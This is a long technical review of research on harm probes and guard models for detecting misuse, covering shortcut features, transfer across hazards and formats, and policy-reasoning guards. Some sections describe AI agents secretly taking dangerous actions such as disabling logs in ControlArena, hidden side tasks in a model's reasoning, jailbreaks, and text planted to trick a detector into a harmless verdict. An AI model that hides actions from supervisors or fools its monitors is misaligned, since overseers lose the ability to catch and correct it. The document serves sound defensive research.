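Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 without dataset A, 1.9 without B and 0.3 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.15. Retention is the lowest ratio, 0.15, so nearly all of the feature's weight depends on dataset C. If the lowest weight had been 1.6, retention would have been 0.8. A negative retention means that removing one dataset switched the feature from evidence of harm to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

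Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and on Llama the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

Six of these 14 features on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so they would look like good evidence of harm in a simple comparison of activation rates. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

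A feature with low retention may still be related to harm. If only one dataset contains a certain attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. For example, InjecAgent is the only dataset in the benchmark with injections in tool output. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one source, but a person still has to judge whether the feature is a surface cue.

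Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with the autoencoder's features and 89.1% with the raw activations, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Information about the source was therefore easily available to the harm probes, but this experiment doesn't show whether they used it.

The harm probe's weights give more direct evidence. Fomin found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. About 9.2% of the probe's weight vector lay within them, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. The signals for dataset and harm therefore overlap somewhat, though most of the probe's weight lay outside those 16 directions.

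### Seven attempted remedies

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make the probes less dependent on their training sources. He tested the last one in the table on Gemma 3 27B and the others on Llama 3.1 8B. The changes appear to be in accuracy on left-out datasets, so they are not strictly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
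| Projecting out the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Domain-adversarial training hides the source of each prompt. Because 11 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, this also hides much of the information about whether a prompt is harmful. The method raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA but lowered it by 9 on the password attacks, and Fomin found no settings that both raised average accuracy and gave stable results across training runs.

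Projecting out the dataset directions, which deletes the part of each activation that lies along them, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points, so the loss came from deleting the dataset directions specifically. They apparently contained information that the probe needed to recognise some attacks.

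Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama 3.1 8B barely changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features made up for the missing ones. The shortcuts may also have mattered little in the first place, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The seven remedies reweighted the same prompts, removed information from the activations or changed the training objective, but none added new data. Fomin did only limited tuning, so one of these methods might work better with other settings.

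### Probes that did well on unfamiliar data

Google DeepMind researchers got far better results with a probe trained on cleaner and more varied prompts. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025) compares ordinary linear probes with probes on autoencoder features. The researchers trained both kinds on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca.

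The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also turned harmful prompts into harmless ones by changing what the user wanted done with the text. In one version, the user asked how many words the original prompt contained, and in another, the user told the model to ignore it. Dangerous text therefore appeared in both the harmful and harmless classes, so a probe that flagged all of it would have made many errors in training.

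The test data included AdvBench, an internal chat dataset, and a set of prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The jailbreaks and harmless transformations were also new. For example, some test prompts asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. On 3,850 test prompts, the ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999.

Smith and colleagues had first removed several surface cues. One of the autoencoder features that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks, since only Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. They also found differences such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting uniform. They acknowledge that their probes would otherwise presumably have learned these cues and generalised less well.

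They found that probes limited to a few autoencoder features did well on familiar data but worse than the ordinary probe on new data. They had expected the limited probes to generalise better, because such probes have less room to pick up irrelevant cues. Fomin's results on this point are mixed. With left-out datasets, raw activations beat autoencoder features on Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.912 against 0.838), but on Gemma 3 27B the autoencoder probe was more accurate (76% against 68%).

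Discussing the DeepMind report, the researcher Sam Marks argued that a fairer test would have people inspect the features and exclude irrelevant ones. Smith and colleagues did something similar when they used the features to clean the data, and both kinds of probe improved.

The near-perfect DeepMind result does not measure transfer from one hazard to another, because HarmBench and AdvBench each cover many hazards. Fomin's test has the same limit. Smith and colleagues trained their probe on HarmBench and tested it partly on AdvBench. Fomin's probe also did well on AdvBench when HarmBench was in training, but it did worse in the reverse direction. AUROC also does not measure whether the old threshold would still work.

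In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found a much larger drop with a training set that also limits how much probes can rely on alarming words. He trained probes for four models on all 450 prompts in XSTest, including the harmful ones, which use the same alarming words as the harmless ones.

On groups of related XSTest prompts held out of training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors, the probes reached only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a test against everyday prompts would have missed these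 false positives.

The thresholds transferred badly too. Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but with the same thresholds the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

It is unclear why these probes did so much worse than DeepMind's. Tsatsos had about a ninth as many training prompts and used models without instruction tuning. His test may also have been harder, because its harmful prompts and its harmless but alarming-sounding ones both came from OR-Bench. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

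### Whether different harms share a direction

A linear probe works by measuring how far an activation lies along one direction. If requests about every hazard moved the activations in the same direction, a probe trained on one hazard could work on all of them. The directions do not have to match exactly. Tsatsos gives a formula, for the simple case in which harmful and harmless activations form two equally round clouds, which can be written as

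AUROC after transfer = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the best probe)).

Here θ is the angle between the old probe's direction and the best direction for the new data, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tsatsos used the relation to compare versions of a model, but the geometry is the same for two hazards. If the best chemical weapons probe had an AUROC of 0.98, a cyberattack probe at 30 degrees to it would reach 0.96 on the same chemical weapons data. At 60 degrees it would reach 0.85, and at 90 degrees 0.5, which is chance.

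*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including weapons, data theft and employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes' weights. This seems like strong evidence for a general harm direction.

The shared direction may instead reflect the training data. Each probe learned from only 10 harmful prompts, and all 55 used the same 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Any difference in style between the harmful dataset and those Alpaca prompts would appear in every probe. The ten words that most strongly activated the weapons probe and the ten for the data theft probe had nine in common, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which supports this suspicion.

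The probes also did poorly on new data. Shah and colleagues combined them into one detector that used the highest of the 55 scores, and tested it on HarmBench and a set of school mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 60% to 65%, depending on which activations the probes used, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher at some middle layers. So learning nearly the same direction for every harm did not make the probes reliable detectors.

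Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) controlled for style more carefully in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. For each of 11 harm categories, they collected 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentence forms. One pair consists of a request for code for a virus that deletes files and a request for code for a tool that backs them up. They averaged the differences in activations within each category's pairs to get a harm direction for that category, and used a mixture of all the categories to get a general one.

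They then subtracted the general direction from each category's direction. In three models, they added the remainder to the activations of harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. If the answer changed to yes, the remainder still contained information about harm that the general direction lacked.

The remainders for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. The remainders for malware, fraud and economic harm had little or no effect, which suggests that they mostly represented the subject. This is encouraging for misuse detectors, since malware and fraud are among the hazards developers want to cover. But Park and colleagues did not train a detector on one category and test it on another, and they kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Ambiguous requests, where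 a detector is most likely to fail, may behave differently.

A direction can also be shared across hazards because it represents refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories than the refusal direction. A probe that learned to detect refusal might therefore transfer well between hazards, but it would fail on jailbreaks that suppress refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while leaving the model's internal signal of harm largely intact. On Qwen2, a detector built on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

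### Guard models on newly written prompts

Researchers who test a published guard model usually cannot leave a dataset out of its training, and they may not know which datasets its developers used. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.4% of the direct harmful requests, while his probe, trained without the dataset containing those requests, flagged 63.9% at the same false-positive rate of 3%. Llama Guard 3 may be better at this task, but its training data may also have included similar prompts.

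*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 score of 1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but a score of 0 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI built the detector for prompt injections, while the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are mostly direct requests. In Fomin's tests, the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but no direct harmful requests.

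For *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) wrote 145 new prompts so that none could have been in a guard model's training data. Many present a request as academic research or company business. The table shows the accuracy of five of the ten guard models he tested, on these prompts and on 1,300 prompts from public datasets.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
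|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Some of the drop comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. More than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard model that rarely flags anything loses accuracy on the new set even if its detection rate stays the same. Across all the data, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of harmless ones. At those rates it would score about 27% on the new prompts, close to its actual 24.8%, so the mix can explain nearly all of its apparent drop.

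Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard, by contrast, caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones. Young suggests that training on the public benchmarks may have inflated the 90% figure, but acknowledges he cannot prove this because the new prompts also differ in style.

Some of the new prompts are also debatable tests of harm detection. One of Young's examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard model that allows this question has not clearly made a mistake. In another, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access a company's database. That request would be suspicious if sent to the company's help desk, but much less so if sent to a general chatbot.

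A detector can also perform poorly despite a small drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, but it classified just under half of the new prompts correctly and misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts overall. In about 11% of cases, it answered the prompt like an ordinary chatbot instead of classifying it.

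## Training on one hazard and testing on another

When one dataset is left out of training, the others usually still cover its hazards. Martin and Roger came closer to testing detectors on a new hazard by training language models on one kind of harm at a time. Their main test was whether training on cyberattack requests helps a model notice misbehaving AI agents.

### The training data and the models

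Martin and Roger built two misuse datasets of about 50,000 synthetic conversations each, one on cyber harm and one on chemical harm. Each conversation is a user's message and a reply. A language model that does not refuse harmful requests generated the conversations from written rules. It first generated 10 kinds of user, each meant to be plausible as either an attacker or an innocent person, and 200 scenarios, half of them harmful. It then wrote up to 15 conversations for each combination. The researchers filtered the conversations using grades from Claude Opus 4.5.

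The design removes some of the cues that misled the probes in earlier experiments. The harmful and harmless conversations in each set come from the same generator and concern the same subject, so a model cannot separate them by source or just by the presence of hacking terms. But the replies to harmful requests comply in step-by-step detail, and a model could use that to tell the conversations apart. About 50,000 of the conversations are also based on only 200 scenarios, which limits their variety.

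The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion, 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each received a set of criteria and a conversation and answered with a single token, 1 or 0. Training rewarded only that token and adjusted a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights fixed.

When Martin and Roger tested transfer, they changed both the data and the question in the prompt. An activation probe has no prompt to change, so their results provide little evidence about whether probes transfer.

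### How much the cyber data helped

The main test used ControlArena, a set of about 4,000 transcripts in which an AI agent works on a coding task. In some transcripts the agent also does something dangerous that nobody requested, and the detector has to pick these out. For comparison, Martin and Roger trained a model directly on transcripts from two ControlArena environments, then tested all the models on two other environments. The measure of transfer is

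share of gain recovered = (AUROC after cyber training − AUROC before) / (AUROC after direct training − AUROC before).

Cyber training recovered 75% of the gain from direct training, with no agent transcripts in the training data. That percentage can make the detector look better than it is. Suppose the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.80 and direct training raised it to 0.96. Recovering 75% of the gain would give 0.92, so the cyber-trained model would misrank 8% of pairs, twice as many as the directly trained model. However, the researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for direct training, which may have put the cyber-trained model at a slight disadvantage.

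Of the unrelated training sets, cyber harm helped most on ControlArena, which Martin and Roger attribute to its similarity to the target. The two tasks share possible markers of intent. The cyber rules list an interest in avoiding detection as a reason to block, and the ControlArena criteria mention disabling logs and hiding actions from supervisors. But both datasets also contain a lot of code, credentials and system commands, which the chemical conversations mostly lack. The chemical rule also differs from the cyber rule in being based on topic rather than purpose. Any of these could explain the advantage of cyber data, so that advantage alone does not show that the model had learned to recognize intent.

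A control experiment suggests that some of the benefit is unrelated to harm. Martin and Roger also trained a model on 25,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative. They tested it on 1,500 samples of written reasoning about biology questions. In some samples, the model that wrote the reasoning was also secretly working on a mathematics problem. The film-review model did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger think this is partly because the starting model was very poorly calibrated on that dataset, and training on reviews improved its calibration.

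If the measure is AUROC, better calibration cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Training on film reviews must have improved the ranking too, perhaps by giving the model practice at expressing a judgement in one token. To estimate how much of the gain from the cyber data comes from learning about harm, one would subtract the gain from film reviews on the same test.

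A test with summaries gives a better idea of what carried over from training on cyber harm. The researchers asked their models to summarise agent transcripts, and had another model check whether each summary mentioned the unrequested action and whether it described the action as suspicious. Direct training raised both rates. Cyber training raised the second but left the first unchanged. It thus seems to have changed how the model judged actions it already noticed, which is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. But a model that had become more suspicious of everything would show the same pattern, and only summaries of innocent transcripts could rule that out.

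Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers paraphrased the criteria or asked for "yes" or "no". One-token training on cyber harm also helped when Qwen3-8B could reason at length before giving a score, raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94.

Some of the harmful cyber requests in this experiment contained text designed to trick the detector into answering 0. Training on these requests also made the detector harder to trick with similar text in the agents' messages, although the size of the effect depended on the learning rate.

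### Adding cyber data to a small target set

A developer facing a new hazard usually has a few labelled examples of it and many of older hazards. Martin and Roger simulated this by training on the ControlArena agent transcripts plus growing amounts of cyber data. Performance on the agent transcripts was still improving when cyber conversations outnumbered them by 14 to 1, even though that much cyber data might have been expected to produce little more than a cyber detector.

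In Ben-David and colleagues' theory, old data can make a classifier less accurate once there are enough new labels, because the classifier has to fit two labelling rules. The prompt probably prevented this, because each training example came with the criteria for its own dataset, so the model could learn to apply one rule to cyber requests and another to agents.

The same study describes a method that doesn't need labelled target data. The model labels the data itself, reasoning at length about each item, then trains on those labels in the one-token format, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, it came close to a model trained on the true labels. This worked because the starting model was much more accurate when it reasoned than when it answered in one token, and because the unlabelled transcripts included plenty of dangerous ones. Ordinary chatbot traffic, by contrast, contains almost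 no examples of a rare hazard to label.

### Overflowing and sticking

Training on one task also caused two failures, which Martin and Roger describe. Both arise when the model infers its task from the training data and neglects the prompt.

One such failure is called overflowing. A model trained on cyber harm, with a prompt about cyber harm, was asked "Is this a cyberattack?" about other kinds of conversation. Its confidence in "yes" rose for chemical harm and misinformation, although the right answer was "no". The training data had given it no reason to distinguish "is this harmful?" from "is this a cyberattack?", because every harmful conversation in the set was a cyber case and the two questions always had the same answer.

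This is an error for a narrow detector, but it is also the study's most direct evidence that a detector can learn more than its hazard's vocabulary. Reliance on words like "exploit" and "payload" would not explain why the model became more confident about a nerve agent.

However, this evidence does not rule out that the model learned to flag detailed, compliant, step-by-step replies, which would also lead it to flag harmful chemical conversations. Testing it on harmless chemistry conversations with equally detailed replies would show whether it had, since a detector that responds to harm should not flag them. A rise in confidence also does not measure how many chemical weapons requests the model would catch at an acceptable false-positive rate.

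Sticking is a failure in which a model keeps giving the answers it learned in training when asked a different question about similar data. After training on harm classification, the model was asked "Is the user French?" about conversations like those it had trained on. It still answered "yes" for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. Sticking did not spoil the ControlArena results because agent transcripts look quite different from the cyber conversations.

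Operators are more exposed to sticking, because users go on sending much the same messages after a company changes its rules.

Both failures largely disappeared when Martin and Roger trained the models on ordinary instructions afterwards, though accuracy on the original task fell slightly. The order of training mattered in an experiment with 3,000 classification examples, whose answers totaled 3,000 tokens, and 200,000 instructions, whose answers totaled about 800 million. Shuffling the two together diluted the classification training and removed much of its benefit. Doing all the classification first preserved the benefit at all three model sizes, and giving the classification examples 125 times as much weight also helped.

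Instruction training may have restored the model's ability to answer the specific question it is given without removing its ability to detect harm in general. Such a model could classify a request about nerve agents as harmful and still answer correctly that it is not a cyberattack. This would suit a developer who wants to use one model for several narrow detectors. To confirm it, researchers would have to ask the corrected model about the same conversations twice, once whether each is a cyberattack and once whether it is harmful.

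### Hazards missing from a broad training set

Developers usually train guard models on many hazards at once, so the practical question is often whether the models recognise a hazard left out of training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests this with a small detector trained on WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, with every prompt on certain risk topics removed. On three of the four topics tested, the detector did about as well as it did with full training, but on copyright violations its accuracy fell to 62.2%.

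This is good evidence of transfer from many hazards to one, which is easier than transfer from a single hazard. A dozen remaining topics probably overlap with much of the missing one. The experiment tested whether the detector would label the unfamiliar prompts unsafe, so it provides little evidence about false alarms on harmless questions about the same topics.

Detectors may transfer badly to copyright because requests that violate it show few signs of malice. Someone who asks for song lyrics names no victim and hides nothing, and the request is a violation only because a rule protects the lyrics. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports a similar case in a deployed guardrail run by the security company Sangfor, which let through requests for help running gambling operations. The guardrail had not been trained on gambling, and the requests were worded in ordinary language. Gambling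 is also legal in many countries, so a detector could hardly learn to flag it from examples of violence or malware.

The performance of commercial and open guard models also varies widely between hazards. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them on the rules of particular platforms and industries. For Instagram's rules, their average F1 was 0.715 on hate speech but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. *Poly-Guard* suggests that developers gave some risks too little attention, and it found that guard models generally miss harmful content more often than they raise false alarms. It does not establish which risks were absent from each model's training data, so the low score could also be because identity misrepresentation is harder to recognise.

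### Professional vocabulary as a new domain

A detector trained on everyday language may miss a harmful purpose expressed in the technical terms of finance, medicine or law. *ExpGuard* gives the example of a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to account for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk.

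Researchers at KakaoBank and the South Korean university KAIST trained a guard model on about 37,000 general examples and 20,000 from the three professions. They also trained a version without the professional examples, which is more useful for judging transfer. The table shows F1 on their professional test set.

| Guard model | Users' prompts | Models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.005 | 0.006 |
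| Llama Guard 3 | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| WildGuard | 0.844 | 0.774 |
| ExpGuard without professional data | 0.853 | 0.920 |
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 0.927 |

General training alone gave a score of 0.853 on prompts, and the professional data added 0.080. That gain may overstate how much professional knowledge the model needed. GPT-4o wrote the harmful professional prompts under instructions to use technical terms and avoid obviously harmful words, while the harmless prompts were made by turning Wikipedia articles into instructions. These two styles were the same in training and testing, so ExpGuard could have learned to tell them apart, while the version without professional data was not trained on them.

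The professional data made almost no difference on responses, possibly because an answer can spell out the harm that a technical term hides in the question. The result might also reflect how the researchers made the data. One model wrote the compliant answers and another wrote the refusals, so a detector that could tell a refusal from an answer would get many of the labels right.

The version without professional data had still been trained on these kinds of hazards, because general safety datasets include fraud and bad medical advice. Mainly the vocabulary and setting were new. The researchers removed all three professions at once and do not report how a guard model trained on finance alone performs when it is tested on law.

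Some of the labels are also doubtful. One example marked harmful is a question about how to make a risk-free profit by betting on the same event with several bookmakers, which isn't always illegal, even according to the accompanying explanation.

A jailbreak test gives further evidence that some guard models respond to the form of a prompt. Llama Guard 3 and the Aegis guard models flagged certain harmful professional prompts more often after researchers disguised them, for example with a cipher. The researchers suggest that these models missed the harm in the plain version and reacted to the disguise.

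### Guard models that reason about a written rule

A developer might cover a hazard that is missing from the training data by describing it in a written policy. Some recent guard models take such a policy as part of their input and reason about it before they answer.

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 10,000 public examples. For each example, the model reads a list of prohibited harms and makes four attempts to reason to a verdict, with no sample reasoning to copy. An attempt earns a reward if it follows the required format and a further reward if the verdict is correct. Training then increases the probability of the attempts whose rewards are above the average for the four.

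Zheng and colleagues tested the result on unfamiliar harms with WildGuardTest, which was not used in training. They ran RSafe with its usual list of harms and again with WildGuardTest's own list. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Guard model | All prompts | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.772 | 0.872 | 0.609 |
| RSafe, usual list | 0.772 | 0.845 | 0.668 |
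| RSafe, list from the test | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.717 |

With its usual policy list, RSafe only matched Llama Guard 3 overall, doing better on disguised prompts and worse on plain ones. Supplying the right list raised its score on both. RSafe therefore made some use of the policy text, more than Sadhu and colleagues found for Latent Policy Guard when they reversed a rule.

It is less certain whether RSafe recognised new hazards. Its training data covered 18 categories of harm from several broad datasets, and Zheng and colleagues do not show that WildGuardTest contains any hazard missing from that data. The new list may have helped mostly by clarifying what the test's creators counted as harmful. Zheng and colleagues also left their non-reasoning version out of this test, so the comparison with Llama Guard 3 cannot separate the effect of reasoning from differences in the underlying models and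 training data.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, better isolated the effect of reasoning. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety dataset, one to give its verdict directly and the other to reason first, using explanations written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They tested both on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, attempts to inject instructions, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA changes what is acceptable in a given setting, such as by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The table shows F1 scores.

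| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Trained to answer directly | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Trained to reason first | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Trained to reason, with added topic rules | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.893 |

On DynaGuardrail, ordinary guard training gave nearly all the improvement, and reasoning added 0.005 to the score. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute that small gain to overlap between DynaGuardrail's policies and the training categories. On CoSA, where a policy may contradict the training rules, ordinary guard training did not help, and reasoning raised the score by 0.064. A model trained to answer directly seems to keep applying the rule it learned, while one that reasons through the policy first is more likely to follow it.

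The last row adds training examples unrelated to harm, in which the model judges whether a conversation stays within the topics an operator has allowed. Training on these arbitrary rules helped the model apply unfamiliar safety policies.

*DynaGuard* (2025) trained a guard model only on synthetic rules, without any list of safety harms. The model's combined score on new rules and a standard safety test rose, but it did not match the best guard models at detecting harm.

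Full reasoning in *Safety Through Reasoning* took about 2.7 times as long per message as a direct answer. Sreedhar and colleagues cut the extra time to 35% by training the model to reason in one sentence. This barely lowered scores on standard safety tests, but on the custom policies the overall score fell to 0.854, which erased most of the benefit of reasoning. A developer could use the faster version for familiar hazards and full reasoning for new or recently changed rules.

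In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes as trained to reason from a policy the developer provides. According to TechInformed, they were more accurate than the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking on an internal OpenAI test with several policies at once. Because the test is internal, outsiders cannot check how closely its policies resemble those used in training.

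OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models to developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. According to TechInformed, OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks. Developers can apparently start covering a hazard by describing it in words before they have labelled examples, but labels are still worth collecting afterwards.

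### The same harm in a new kind of input

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in transfer between formats rather than between hazards. The researchers used a language model to present each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a user's prompt, a longer conversation, and the record of one or more AI agents at work. They then trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters to represent versions of the same case similarly and different cases differently.

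The trained model's F1 was on average 0.45 higher than that of Qwen3Guard, the guard model it was built from, across three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies. F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.66 on agent records, from 0.04 to 0.65 on one set of policy violations, and from 0.57 to 0.75 on another. Removing the training step that pulls versions of a case together lowered the average by about 0.20, so that step accounts for much of the benefit.

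The gains are large partly because the original model caught almost nothing on two of the tests. The final scores are modest. If half the items in a test are unsafe, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.66 could still involve many false alarms.

Pham and colleagues say they do not claim robustness to new safety domains. Their training changes each case's format but not its hazard, and the 1,000 cases come from public datasets that cover many hazards. They show that a guard model can become less dependent on format, which removes one obstacle to transfer.

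### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained a separate detector on each of several hazards and tested every detector on all of them, with harmless expert text from each field included. For five hazards, this would mean five detectors and 25 tests, 20 of them on a hazard the detector wasn't trained on. Testing every combination matters because transfer may work better in one direction than the other. A detector trained on cyber requests, where the label depends on purpose, might do reasonably well on fraud, while one trained on a list of forbidden chemicals might do badly on both cyber requests and fraud.

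The harmless text in a transfer test matters as much as the harmful text. If a cyber detector flagged 90% of chemical weapons requests but also 90% of chemistry students' questions, the first figure would not be evidence of good transfer. Shah and colleagues' tests of their 55 single-harm probes included no harmless expert text, so they would not have revealed this fault.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) carefully separates hazard categories to study transfer between them. A language model assigned each AdvBench prompt to every category it fitted. To study transfer from one category to another, the researchers kept only prompts that belonged to the first and not the second, and checked the result by hand. They took the test prompts from another dataset and removed any that also belonged to the first category. They used this procedure to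 find and delete the parts of a model that produce harmful text, so their conclusion that different harms share a mechanism is about generation, but the same filtering would work for detectors.

*SciHazard* (2026) contains 600 harmless expert questions that use the alarming terms of hazardous scientific questions but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. A grid of training and test hazards would need similar questions for cyberattacks, fraud and every other hazard it covers. Preferably, these would come from a different generator than the training data, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising the generator's style.

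Martin and Roger already have the data for a small version of this test. Their cyber and chemical sets each contain harmful and harmless conversations on the same subject, but the transfer tests they report use agent transcripts and hidden reasoning. Scoring the cyber-trained model on all the chemical conversations, and the chemical-trained model on all the cyber ones, would fill a two-by-two grid of training and test domains. The film-review model could serve as the baseline, to separate what the detectors learned about harm from what they gained by practice at answering.

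## Tests on expert talk, long inputs and multi-turn conversations

Most of the prompts in the experiments so far are a few sentences long and ask for one thing. In real use, biologists discuss pathogens for pages with no bad purpose, programmers paste in whole codebases, and attackers can spread a request over many messages. Researchers have tested detectors under each of these conditions. They didn't test transfer from one hazard to another, but the results give a better idea of what a detector responds to when the topic doesn't reveal the user's purpose.

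### Technical terms in harmless biology

He and colleagues studied probes that score a conversation about biological or chemical weapons while the model is still writing its answer. Anthropic had trained such probes on a lot of harmless expert text, but the probes still fired on single technical terms. One flagged a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and had suggested "Neo-Ebola".

He and colleagues put much of the blame on how the probe combines its scores. People label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to produce a score at every token t. It computes

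z_t = w · ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t holds the activations from every layer, and then averages the latest 16 scores to get a smoother window score, z̄_t. In training, the older method weighted each window in proportion to exp(z̄_t), so a window that scored 5 counted about 148 times as much as one that scored 0. A few windows could therefore decide the result for a long exchange, and the name of a dangerous agent is an easy way to produce a few high scores.

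The new method averages the K highest window scores instead:

z_seq = (sum of the K highest z̄_t) / K, with K = 8.

Training then compares σ(z_seq) with the label. To match its label, a harmful exchange needs eight windows with high scores, while a harmless one needs low scores even in its eight highest-scoring windows.

A second term penalises uneven scores. Each window gets a weight p_t = σ(z̄_t / 2), which is larger for more suspicious windows. If μ is the weighted average of the window scores, the penalty is their weighted variance:

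V = Σ p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t.

The full training loss is

cross-entropy + 0.01 × (1 − y) × V,

where y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The factor (1 − y) switches the penalty off for harmful exchanges, because an attacker may make a request early on and return to it much later. When the researchers applied the penalty to every exchange, results got slightly worse.

The method is meant to require evidence from several places in the text, and it does work better in tests, but its formulas don't strictly enforce that requirement. The windows overlap, so each token belongs to 16 of them, and one extreme token can raise all eight of the top windows. Suppose every token in a harmless text scores −1 except one that scores 31. Sixteen windows then average 1, so z_seq is also 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of harm. The variance penalty discourages such spikes only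 weakly. With 100 windows, it would add about 0.007 to a cross-entropy loss of 1.31.

The table shows results for two models on two biology tests. In the first, the harmless examples are ordinary chats. In the second, both the harmful and the harmless examples are conversations about biology. The measure is the AUROC variant that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and guessing would score about 2%. The older probe's scores in the second test are calculated from the averages that He and colleagues report.

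| Model | Ordinary chats, older probe | Ordinary chats, new probe | Biology conversations, older probe | Biology conversations, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.7% | 94.1% | 35.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.2% | 95.2% | 46.9% | 74.0% |

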